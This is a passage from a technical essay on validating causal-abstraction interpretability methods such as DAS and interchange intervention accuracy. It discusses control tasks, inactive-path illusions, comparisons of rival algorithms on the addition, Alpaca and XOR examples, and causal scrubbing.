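effect = log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p*(y_s) / p*(y_b) ]

where y_b and y_s are the right next words for base and source, p is the network's probability on the base before the swap, and p* is the probability after it. If the network gives "he" 80 percent and "she" 10 percent before the swap, and the reverse afterwards, the effect is log(8 × 8) = 4.2. An inert swap scores 0. Then

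selectivity = effect on the real task − effect on the control task

The benchmark takes this difference at each layer and each part of the sentence, keeps the best part for each layer, and averages over layers. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, who built it, tested nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, always swapping a single direction. They compared DAS with methods that don't use the model's output after a swap. These included a linear probe, which finds the direction that best separates the two classes, and the difference in means, which is the direction from the average state of one class to that of the other. Each cell lists the effect, then the selectivity.

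| Model | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 → 1.84 | 1.16 → 1.38 | 1.04 → 1.24 |
| 70M | 7.60 → 2.87 | 2.70 → 2.86 | 2.12 → 2.15 |
| 160M | 7.93 → 2.93 | 3.13 → 3.27 | 2.23 → 2.34 |
| 1.4B | 9.58 → 2.99 | 3.48 → 4.08 | 3.06 → 3.21 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 → 2.48 | 3.42 → 3.79 | 2.91 → 2.85 |

DAS has the largest effect in every model, but it has the highest selectivity only in the three smallest. The probe has higher selectivity than DAS in models with at least 160 million parameters, and the difference in means also does in models with at least 1.4 billion.

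One task shows why the correction matters. The smallest model must choose between "ever" and "never" after subjects such as "No consultant", and it is right only 38 percent of the time. Replacing the whole activation has an effect of 0.10, while DAS has an effect of 5.50 along a single direction but a selectivity of 1.13.

The new ranking overstates how well the probes do, though. Renaming the classes doesn't change which sentences belong together, so a probe learns essentially the same direction in both versions, and there is no reason to expect that direction to make "dog" more likely than "give". The control therefore subtracts almost nothing from a probe's score. Chance effects can even raise the result, because the benchmark picks the best location after subtracting. In the smallest model, for example, a random direction has an effect of 0.03 but a selectivity of 0.08. Selectivity is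 a useful correction to the DAS figure but weak evidence that probes find better directions. *CausalGym* concludes only that access to the outputs during training explains much of the advantage of DAS.

The two words come from the Alpaca paper by Wu and colleagues, whose search could make a random LLaMA-7B produce them. *CausalGym* cites this as a finding about irrelevant labels, separate from the finding about random networks, but the Alpaca paper reports it only for the random network and gives no score. *CausalGym*'s own results are better evidence that DAS can make trained networks produce irrelevant labels.

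A researcher who uses IIA instead of odds should rescale each score by its own floor before subtracting. A swap that has no effect may score 50 percent on a real two-label task but about zero on the control, because the network rarely outputs "dog" without intervention.

### A variable with no role in the task

The dog-and-give control still contains a real distinction that the search can copy. A stricter control makes the variable itself arbitrary, an idea Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how the researcher gives each distinct word a random label and applies it to every occurrence of that word. For example, "walk" might become a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising the labels. Its selectivity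 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

The addition task allows a close equivalent for swaps. The researcher takes the hundred combinations of X and Y and shuffles their sums, so that (2, 3) might get 14 instead of 5. The high-level model now predicts the source's shuffled sum plus the base's Z. The shuffled variable takes the same values as X + Y with the same frequencies. The floor is still 10 percent, but it now comes from the rule that fixes the sum at 11. The researcher then runs DAS with the same subspace size, number of pairs, training steps and seeds as before. If it reaches 60 percent on the shuffled sums and 70 percent on the real ones, memorisation could account for most of the 70 percent.

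The test pairs for this control have to reuse combinations from training. The shuffled sum of a new combination can't be predicted from the others, so even an alignment that had memorised the training set would score at the floor on held-out combinations, and subtracting that score would not correct for memorisation.

A high control score is hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in the representation. That doubt is reasonable, because a state that identifies a word also identifies any label assigned to that word. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),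 rightly concludes only that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe used the relevant structure.

Shuffling labels only within groups controls for differences between the groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to distinguish hidden states that work when patched in from those that fail. States from early in a chain of reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average AUC-ROC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For swaps, the researcher can likewise shuffle the variable's values within each sentence template, so that differences between templates can't produce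 the gap.

As with random networks, a wide gap doesn't separate X + Y from Y + Z, which would probably beat the shuffled sums too.

### A random subspace of the same size

The researcher keeps the layer, the token and the number of swapped dimensions but replaces the learned directions with random ones. Wu and colleagues measured Alpaca's baseline this way, using the subspace size learned in training. At one high-scoring location in layer 10, the IIA for the Left and Right Boundary model fell from 83 to 53 percent with random directions. This rules out that any swap of this size at this location would have scored 83 percent.

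A random subspace is a weak control for a trained one, because swapping it has little effect. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, k/d of the squared length of any given vector. For 256 of the addition network's 4,608 dimensions, that is 5.6 percent of the squared length of the difference between source and base. Each variable in Alpaca took up 5 to 10 percent of the state, so swapping a random subspace of that size would also do little, and a score near 50 percent is about what a swap with no effect would give. Drawing many random subspaces and keeping the best hardly helps, because in so many dimensions nearly all of them are close to the average.

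Any direction with some effect on the output would beat this control, and DAS is trained to find such directions. A fair comparison also trains DAS on the random target, either the shuffled sums or the arbitrary labels.

### A place where the variable cannot yet exist

A language model that reads from left to right can't compute a sum before it has read both numbers, so a researcher can train DAS at an earlier token and expect it to fail. Wu and colleagues used the token just before the first digit of the amount that Alpaca has to judge. This control is sound for the two boundary models, since Alpaca can't have compared an amount it hasn't read. But the prompt gives both prices before the amount, so the network could already be storing the price range at that token, which makes the control unsound for Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity.

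In the addition task, the state at the first token contains X and nothing about Y. After a swap there, the predicted answer depends on the source's Y, which is equally likely to be any of ten numbers, so no alignment, however flexible, can score above 10 percent. A higher score would mean there is a flaw in the experiment, such as a bug or pairs in which base and source tend to share Y. The early token is therefore a good check on the data and code, but it doesn't test the power of the search.

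For that, the researcher needs a location that has the relevant information but plays little part in using it.

### Swaps that work through an inactive path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can succeed at such locations by opening a path that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. In two dimensions, it has these hidden units:

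h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + x

The last x reaches the output through a connection that bypasses both units (in the paper, a third hidden unit carries it). The first unit is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

Take 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swap along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2.

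1. The hidden states are (1, 0) and (5, 0), so they differ by (4, 0).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (2, 2).
3. Adding it to the base gives (3, 2).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value.

The same happens for every pair, so the IIA is 100 percent. But swapping h₁ alone, h₂ alone or both units together gives an output of 1. The diagonal works because it picks up the difference from the disconnected unit and writes half of it into the dormant one. The gender neuron that Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagined works the same way.

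For a direction at angle θ to the first axis, the swap moves the output by sin 2θ times the difference between source and base. This effect averages to zero over random angles, but a search trained on the output will settle at 45 degrees, where the swap moves the output by the full difference. The 45-degree direction would therefore look excellent compared with a random-direction control.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, using the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had already traced the mechanism by hand. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record which name position to avoid, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that record to pick the right name. The layer 8 MLP sits between these two groups and has 3,072 hidden units, which seemed to contribute little. A matrix compresses these units to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output,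 which leaves many disconnected directions.

They trained DAS to find one direction for name order in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Their main measure was the percentage by which a swap reduces the network's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. At 100 percent, the two names are equally likely.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
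|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all units | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect after removal of the part that can't influence the output, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. Memorised names don't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The pattern also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces. The search found a direction with an even stronger effect when the MLP had random weights.

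### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and found an IIA of 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream. Since GPT-2 gets more than 90 percent of the prompts right, they interpret 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50 percent reduction in preference can leave behaviour unchanged, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

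The actual case differs from that example. GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent cut in the log-odds reduces this to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one component. But the objection still holds for IIA scores, because the MLP direction would not have produced an IIA score of 70.

A second experiment had stronger effects, with a single direction able to make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on one pair of facts, so it fits the trivial model and has probably overfitted. Neither experiment therefore shows an inactive path producing a high IIA on new inputs. Later work on real models by Sutter, Yao and colleagues comes closer to showing this.

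The reply also argues that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail the test. In the three-unit version of the small network, both sides treat the third unit as the real path. Without its disconnected part, its direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length of 0.45. Swaps normally use directions of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output back to 5. The reply acknowledges in a footnote that the original code rescales, but claims that this makes the discrepancy larger. A direct calculation shows that the discrepancy vanishes. The rescaled test still isn't much use in this network, because the layer has only one connected direction and the misleading diagonal also passes, so the evidence for the test has to come from GPT-2.

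The underlying disagreement is about whether paths that cancel each other out are real. If the diagonal is one of the coordinates, the three-unit network computes x − x + x, and the swap replaces only the first x. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about the network and one of several correct descriptions of it. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains its own pair of cancelling copies.

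Each side accepts part of the other's case. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace swaps, and they hold that DAS found a faithful direction in the residual stream. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the direction that most affects the later heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLP layers, and that swaps alone can't single out one correct account of a network.

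### What a high score establishes if the path is normally unused

In the two-unit example, the perfect score shows that setting the diagonal makes the network behave as if its input had changed, which is enough for someone who only wants to steer the network. The score doesn't show that the network reads its input from the diagonal, because h₂ is 0 in every ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues see the same gap in ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and an inactive path would explain why.

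Like the proposed location, the proposed algorithm can be wrong. Suppose the addition network stores X and Y separately in directions that later layers ignore. Some direction then also encodes their sum, and a swap could write the difference between the two inputs' sums into a dormant direction that changes the answer. The X + Y model might therefore score well even on a network that adds all three numbers in one step.

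The easiest check is to swap the whole component. If this has almost no effect but swapping one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction probably relies on an inactive path. The check can give a false alarm, because swapping the whole component also carries over interfering information, and later components sometimes compensate. It also helps to see whether the swapped state occurs on ordinary inputs. In the example, h₂ becomes 2, a value it never takes on those inputs.

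Holding the direction at its average value, a common test of whether a network depends on it, fails here. Because this intervention also changes h₂, it would make the output in the example constant, wrongly suggesting that the network depends on the diagonal.

The location of the swap also matters. Every later computation at a token reads from its residual stream, so no earlier signal at that token can bypass a swap there, and Makelov and colleagues consider such swaps less prone to the problem. The addition study has the same advantage because it searches the full state after each layer. But the three-unit layer is also a bottleneck, and the diagonal still scores 100 percent there. Training DAS on arbitrary labels at the same location gives some idea of how easily the search can create a causal path that the model doesn't normally use.

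## Comparing rival algorithms on the same network

A proposed algorithm can pass every control described so far even if the network uses a different one. In the addition task, computing X + Y first and computing Y + Z first would probably both pass. A score of 95 percent for X + Y is good evidence that the network adds X and Y first if Y + Z scores 40 percent under the same conditions, but hardly any evidence if Y + Z scores 94 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which alternatives the researcher tested.

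Comparing rival algorithms can rule some out, but it can't prove that the network uses the one that scores best, even when that one leads by a wide margin. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues conclude that a faithful account of a network must predict the effects of swaps, but that predicting them isn't sufficient to make an account faithful, even with linear maps.

### Setting up a fair comparison

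Rival models give the same answers on ordinary inputs but have different intermediate variables. To compare them, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. List the algorithms that solve the task, including ones in which the network has not yet combined anything at the layer under study.
2. Run the alignment search for each algorithm with the same layers, tokens, subspace sizes, training pairs, training steps and seeds.
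3. Choose each algorithm's best alignment on the same validation pairs.
4. Score all of them on the same held-out pairs, each against its own predictions and its own floor, and apply the paired significance test to the differences.

Some algorithms on the list may predict the same outputs under every interchange intervention, and these should count as one hypothesis. For example, a model that stores 20 − (X + Y) and later subtracts it from 20 predicts the same output as the X + Y model for every swap, because each value of one variable corresponds to exactly one value of the other.

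Giving every rival the same subspace size can also favour one of them. A sum is a single number and may fit in a few directions, but a variable that holds two prices probably needs more. A small subspace would then lower the second hypothesis's score just because its variable needs more directions. Testing every rival at several subspace sizes shows whether the ranking depends on the size chosen.

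### One subspace each, or one subspace for all

The procedure above finds the best alignment for each rival separately, so it tests whether the layer contains some subspace that behaves like that rival's proposed variable. Several rivals can score 100 percent because they may use different subspaces.

A different comparison fixes one subspace and scores the same swaps against each rival algorithm's predictions, which shows what that subspace carries. For example, the base could be (2, 3, 4) and the source (3, 5, 8), whose numbers are larger by 1, 2 and 4.

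| What the swap carries across | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 9 |
| X | 10 |
| Y | 11 |
| X + Y | 12 |
| Z | 13 |
| X + Z | 14 |
| Y + Z | 15 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 |

Each hypothesis predicts a different output, so a single swap identifies one row. About a third of random pairs distinguish all eight rows this way.

If the only comparison is between X + Y and Y + Z, nearly any random pair will do. The two models predict the same output only when X and Z change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in 6.7 percent of random pairs. The other 93.3 percent are discriminating pairs, on which the predictions differ.

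A single subspace can match both models only on the 6.7 percent of pairs where they agree, so its two scores can add up to at most 106.7 percent. If it scores 70 percent for X + Y, it can't score more than 36.7 percent for Y + Z. This limit doesn't apply when each model has its own subspace.

A subspace trained for X + Y naturally favours X + Y, so the researcher should train one for each rival and score both against both sets of predictions. Suppose a layer still holds X, Y and Z separately. The search for X + Y finds the directions for X and Y, and the search for Y + Z finds those for Y and Z:

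| | X + Y predictions | Y + Z predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace trained for X + Y | 100% | 6.7% |
| Subspace trained for Y + Z | 6.7% | 100% |

The network hasn't added X and Y yet, but a researcher looking only at the top row might conclude that it adds them first. The fixed-subspace comparison can't distinguish these cases, because carrying X and Y separately has the same effect as carrying their sum. The researcher has to look inside the subspace for a part that carries X alone, much as Geiger and colleagues did in BERT.

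### When random pairs do not separate the rivals

Pîslar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Boolean expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with an optional "not" before each variable and before the whole bracket. There are 64 possible inputs. A direct algorithm evaluates the bracket and then applies the outer "not" if there is one. A rival algorithm first applies the outer "not" to each part, using De Morgan's laws, by which "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)".

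In the direct algorithm, the variable for the first part of the expression is the value of X after its own optional "not". In the De Morgan version, the outer "not" has also been applied to it. The two algorithms predict different outputs only if the base and source differ in their outer "not" (half of all pairs) and the other part of the base doesn't determine the output by itself (half of those). They therefore disagree on only 25 percent of random pairs. A subspace that perfectly carried the direct variable would score 75 percent for the De Morgan variable, the same as a swap with no effect.

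Pîslar and colleagues found that, in layer 10, each model on its own could cover all 64 inputs at an IIA threshold of 80 percent. This includes the direct and De Morgan versions of this variable, but the threshold is only about 5 points above the floor for both.

Discriminating pairs can be much rarer. Suppose a network answers "yes" only when three independent conditions A, B and C all hold, and each holds in 10 percent of inputs. It might combine A with B first, or B with C first. These hypotheses disagree on only about 0.2 percent of random pairs, and always answering "no" matches 99.9 percent of either hypothesis's predictions. Both hypotheses would get excellent scores, so comparing them would not show which conditions the network combines first.

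The researcher then has to build the pairs:

- If A and B hold in the source but C doesn't, and C holds in the base but A doesn't, the A-with-B model predicts "yes" and the B-with-C model predicts "no".
- If B and C hold in the source but A doesn't, and A holds in the base but C doesn't, the predictions are the other way round.

A test set needs equal numbers of both kinds of pair. Otherwise, a network that always gave the same answer after a swap would appear to support one of the models. The score on these pairs should be reported alongside the score on random pairs, since a network could pass the constructed pairs and fail elsewhere.

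*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for narrowing down the candidates. Each round runs an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discards those that predicted the wrong result, until no permitted intervention would separate the survivors. If the true model was among the candidates, every survivor agrees with it on all permitted interventions. With only two possible outputs, each intervention splits the candidates into at most two groups, so separating eight candidates can take three or more interventions.

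Researchers tested the procedure on image classifiers that read three handwritten digits, each in ink whose hue matched the digit's size. Classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels 26 percent of the time. Hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based labels at the same rate. More images of the original kind could not have revealed this. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network responded to.

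The guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the certificates for that unit could be false without any sign of error. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69 percent of the false certificates. Random interventions are therefore worth adding to the chosen ones, even after only one candidate remains.

For a partial IIA, a researcher can use the selection rule but not the elimination rule. A candidate that scores 95 percent still fails some swaps, so discarding candidates after one failure would soon leave none. Counting each candidate's successes and failures on the discriminating pairs is more useful.

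### The addition network, layer by layer

Pîslar and colleagues tested seven models of the addition network, one for each nonempty combination of X, Y and Z. Each model gave one variable its own subspace. They used the same training settings and three main subspace sizes for all seven. They also tried four smaller sizes for the X model and the full-sum model, but the main comparison uses 256 dimensions for every model.

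What matters is which models fit together, because each stage of the computation leaves a different set of quantities available.

| What the network has added | Models that should fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All seven |
| X + Y | X + Y, Z, full sum |
| Y + Z | Y + Z, X, full sum |
| X + Z | X + Z, Y, full sum |
| Everything | Full sum only |

The full-sum model is trivial, so it fits at every layer. Up to layer 4, the separate X, Y and Z models also fit well, so the network evidently hasn't combined the numbers yet. At layer 11, only the full sum fits. Between these layers, the scores change gradually and no nontrivial model is fully accurate. The most accurate nontrivial models there are X + Y and Z, ahead of Y + Z and X + Z.

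This matches the pattern in the second row, but less clearly. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that X + Y has the advantage because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it has access to X but not yet to Z.

Reading order could also produce some of this advantage without any addition. Information about X can spread to every later token, but information about Z can reach only the tokens from Z onwards. Z may therefore be easier to separate from the rest of the state, and the rest is exactly what the swap of X + Y carries. The lower scores of the separate X and Y models count against this explanation, since a network that still held both numbers intact should allow a swap of either one. But these models score lower partly because spreading makes X harder to isolate, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference that explains.

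The comparison supports only the conclusion that, if the network forms a partial sum in the middle layers, X + Y is the best candidate of the three. The evidence would be much stronger if X + Y fit perfectly at some layer where X and Y separately failed, but there is no such layer.

### Four algorithms for Alpaca

The Alpaca study by Wu and colleagues is the best-known comparison of this kind. Its two boundary models scored 90 and 86 percent, compared with 72 percent for Bracket Identity and 70 percent for Mid-point Distance. Each search ran with three seeds, and these scores come from the best seed.

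The models make different predictions. For example, a base might have a range of 2.00 to 6.00 dollars and an amount of 5.00, and a source a range of 4.00 to 9.00 dollars and an amount of 3.00. The source's amount is below its lower limit, so Left Boundary predicts "no" after the swap. Bracket Identity replaces the base's range with the source's, which contains 5.00, so it predicts "yes". Mid-point Distance replaces only the midpoint of the base's range with the source's, 6.50, and keeps the base's half-width of 2.00. It also predicts "yes" here, but if the base's amount were 8.80, it would predict "no" and Bracket Identity would still predict "yes".

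The two boundary models are compatible with each other, so the comparison that matters is between them and the other two models. Both boundary models predict the same output when a swap replaces the result of the lower-price comparison, and Left and Right Boundary also makes a prediction about the upper price. Its slightly lower score may only mean that aligning two variables is harder than aligning one, as Wu and colleagues suggest.

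The location of the high scores also favours the boundary models, which score high in a few places and low elsewhere. Their scores peak around layer 10 at one token shortly after the amount, drop over the next few tokens and rise again at the last one, where Alpaca gives its answer. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca computes the comparison at the earlier token and later copies the result to the last one. The two weaker hypotheses score above the floor almost everywhere, without this pattern.

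The researchers also tested a change of output format by applying the alignment trained with "yes" and "no" to prompts that ask for "True" and "False". The best IIA fell by only about a point, with the clearest losses in the top three layers at the last token. So at most locations, the subspace doesn't simply encode the word Alpaca is about to produce.

However, the search began just before the amount, so it left out the tokens that state the price range. Those tokens are the most natural place to look for the variables in two of the four hypotheses, the range itself and its middle, and later layers could read either variable directly from there. The low scores show that the tokens searched don't carry these variables well, but Alpaca may still compute them elsewhere.

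Wu and colleagues write that even a score of 100 percent would identify a correct structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction", and that they could test only the causal models they had thought of. They didn't test a three-way variable for "below, inside or above the range", which would also be consistent with good scores for the boundary models.

### Several algorithms with perfect scores

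Researchers can test exhaustively whether other abstractions are also correct when the network is very small. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They looked for every way of aligning a logical formula with the neurons and kept those with an IIA of 100 percent for every variable.

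In their main example, they tried two formulas by hand and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each formula. For another network of the same size, they tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a fixed depth. Four passed, with 12 perfect alignments in total.

The number of perfect alignments grew quickly with network size, from a median of 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 with five. These medians exclude networks with none. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Training to a very low error also reduced the number of algorithms slightly.

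Méloux and colleagues also report far larger totals, such as 45,543 interpretations for the main example. These come from a different method, which finds a subnetwork that computes XOR by itself and then assigns a logic gate to each of its neurons. That method doesn't use swaps, so the larger totals provide little evidence about IIA.

The four formulas that passed deserve a closer look, because they are less different than they seem:

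- "Not both, and at least one"
- "Not (both or neither)"
- The second formula, followed by "and at least one"
- The third formula rewritten so that its parts have opposite truth values

The first two formulas use the same pair of neurons, with "true" and "false" exchanged. They predict the same result for every swap, just as X + Y and 20 − (X + Y) do. The last two are related in the same way. Merging the equivalent formulas leaves two algorithms, one of which works out the answer and then adds a redundant step. The other 52 formulas failed, so IIA excluded most of the candidates on this network, and few researchers would care about the difference between the two algorithms that remain.

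Exchanging labels doesn't explain every difference between the perfect alignments, because they also differ in which of two neurons carries "at least one". The searches covered only sets of whole neurons. A search over rotated directions, like DAS, would cover more possible alignments.

XOR is a very weak test, however. Its two binary inputs give only 16 ordered pairs, each with two possible outputs, while a rival in the addition task has to match a million pairs with 28 possible answers. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger networks might behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears should demonstrate it. Their larger example, a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, concerns subnetworks instead of swaps, so whether IIA has the same problem at that scale remains open.

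### Tests that accept different hypotheses

Researchers can also reach different verdicts on the same hypothesis because they use different tests. Like an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing (Chan et al., 2022) copies activations between inputs, but only where the hypothesis implies that the copying makes no difference. Suppose the hypothesis is that some part of the addition network carries X + Y. Causal scrubbing replaces that part's activations with those from another prompt with the same sum and checks whether performance suffers. An interchange intervention can also use a prompt with a different sum and check whether the answer changes by the amount the hypothesis predicts.

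In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) examined these two approaches and a third that checks each step of the algorithm separately. They found that every method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

It is easy to construct a hypothesis that passes causal scrubbing but fails under interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose a researcher claims that one small component carries the entire prompt. Causal scrubbing then replaces the component's activation only with one from an identical prompt. This changes nothing, so the hypothesis passes whatever the component does. Under IIA, swapping in the component's activation from a different source prompt should produce the source's full answer. If the component carries only part of the information needed for that answer, the hypothesis fails.

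In an example of the opposite case, a network outputs whether a number lies between 5 and 10 by taking a majority vote of five identical units, each of which checks the whole condition. The false hypothesis is that two units check "at least 5", two check "at most 10" and one checks both, and that the answer is "yes" if at least four of the five checks succeed. Swapping one unit at a time never changes the majority, and the hypothesis also predicts no change, so the IIA is 100 percent.

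Causal scrubbing rejects this hypothesis. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, the network outputs "yes" a third of the time. For the input 7, the hypothesis allows the first two units to take their activations from 18, which is also at least 5, and the next two to take theirs from 1, which is also at most 10. Any unit that takes its activation from 18 or 1 outputs "no". The network then outputs "yes" for 7 in only 11 of the 16 combinations of activations, and its overall rate of "yes" falls from 33 to 23 percent.

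IIA also reveals the error if the researcher swaps two units together. If the base is 7 and the source for both "at least 5" units is 1, the hypothesis predicts "no" because only three checks succeed. But the network outputs "yes" because it still has three votes out of five.

The tests also treat partial failures differently. Causal scrubbing compares average performance over a dataset, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, while IIA counts every mismatch. Passing both tests is therefore stronger evidence for a hypothesis than passing either alone. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing, DAS and several other methods in terms of causal abstraction, which makes their assumptions easier to compare, but a 95 percent result in one method still isn't equivalent to a 95 percent result in another.

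### Ways to narrow the field

More interventions help whenever an untried swap would separate the remaining candidate algorithms, but not when the candidates agree on every swap. In the XOR networks, the researchers had already used every pair of inputs.

Swapping several variables at once is a stricter test than swapping each alone, as the voting network shows. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, so joint swaps might have eliminated some of their perfect alignments. Each intervention in the Alpaca study used a single source, so the study never combined the lower-price comparison from one source with the upper-price comparison from another. That combination would be a natural next test of Left and Right Boundary. In the addition network, a researcher could take X + Y from one prompt and Z from a second, put both into a third, and check whether the answer is the sum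 of the two imported values.

Another option is to prefer the simpler algorithm. This is a reasonable way to drop the redundant step in the XOR formulas, but it can't decide between X + Y and Y + Z, which are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra component is reason enough to dismiss a different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. A preference for simplicity can also favor the trivial model, which is the simplest of all. To counter this, we can prefer stronger hypotheses, which specify intermediate steps on more inputs. If two models have similar scores, the one that made more predictions had more chances to fail.

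It also helps to know whether two explanations differ enough that we need to choose between them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares two networks without requiring anyone to write down the algorithm. It makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then compares internal states. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 if a network's own variants resemble it no more than the other network does, in which case the two networks probably share an algorithm. Congruity is near 0 if the network's own variants are always closer.

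To check the method, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 variants of each. Four sort the list and two count its members. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely related the algorithms were. On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, though two Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected.

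The method compares networks, so it can't by itself show whether a single network computes X + Y or Y + Z first. A researcher could build reference networks that add in each order and see which one the trained network resembles. Making variants of the trained network also requires knowing which of its components don't matter. That knowledge comes from an earlier circuit analysis, so errors in that analysis can affect the variants.

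Finally, a researcher can accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system differently but make identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network's behaviour, two algorithms that predict the results of every relevant swap equally well may both be useful. This is less satisfactory if the aim is to learn whether the network adds X and Y before it reaches Z, because the answer differs between the two algorithms. In that case the researcher should report both, along with the untested kinds of pair for which their predictions differ.

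## Finding out whether the failures have a pattern

A researcher can only compare algorithms that someone has thought of. If none of them scores close to 100 percent, the failed swaps may help the researcher find one that is missing. At a score of 70 percent, three swaps in ten failed, meaning that the network's output differed from the high-level model's prediction. The researcher already has the results of those swaps, so looking for a pattern often takes few or no new runs of the network.

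### Where each explanation puts the failures

Suppose a researcher swaps each of 1,000 inputs into every other one, and 70 percent of the swaps succeed. The possible explanations for the other 30 percent predict that different swaps will fail.

If the alignment is right but slightly imprecise, swaps will sometimes fail when two outputs are nearly tied. A failed swap will fail again when repeated, but no simple property of the inputs will predict which swaps fail. Each input takes part in 1,998 swaps, and about 70 percent of them should succeed, with a standard error of one percentage point. Even a few inputs with a 50 percent success rate would be hard to reconcile with scattered failures.

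If the network uses the proposed algorithm on only some inputs, as Pîslar and colleagues assume in their combined models, the failures concentrate on the other inputs. In the simplest case, a swap succeeds only when the network uses the algorithm on both inputs. A score of 70 percent then requires the network to use it on about 84 percent of inputs. Those inputs succeed in about 84 percent of their swaps, and the rest succeed in almost none.

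If the swapped part carries a different variable that correlates with the hypothesized one, the inputs split into groups, and the property that defines the groups is a clue to what the hypothesis got wrong. In the addition task, suppose the hypothesis is that the part carries X + Y, but it carries only X. The output then matches the prediction exactly when base and source have the same Y, so the prompts fall into ten groups, one for each value of Y, and swaps succeed only within a group. If the part carried Y + Z, the groups would consist of prompts with the same X − Z.

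These two errors give scores of only 10 and 6.7 percent. A wrong variable can more easily reach 70 percent in a task with two possible answers, because many swaps between groups give the right answer by chance.

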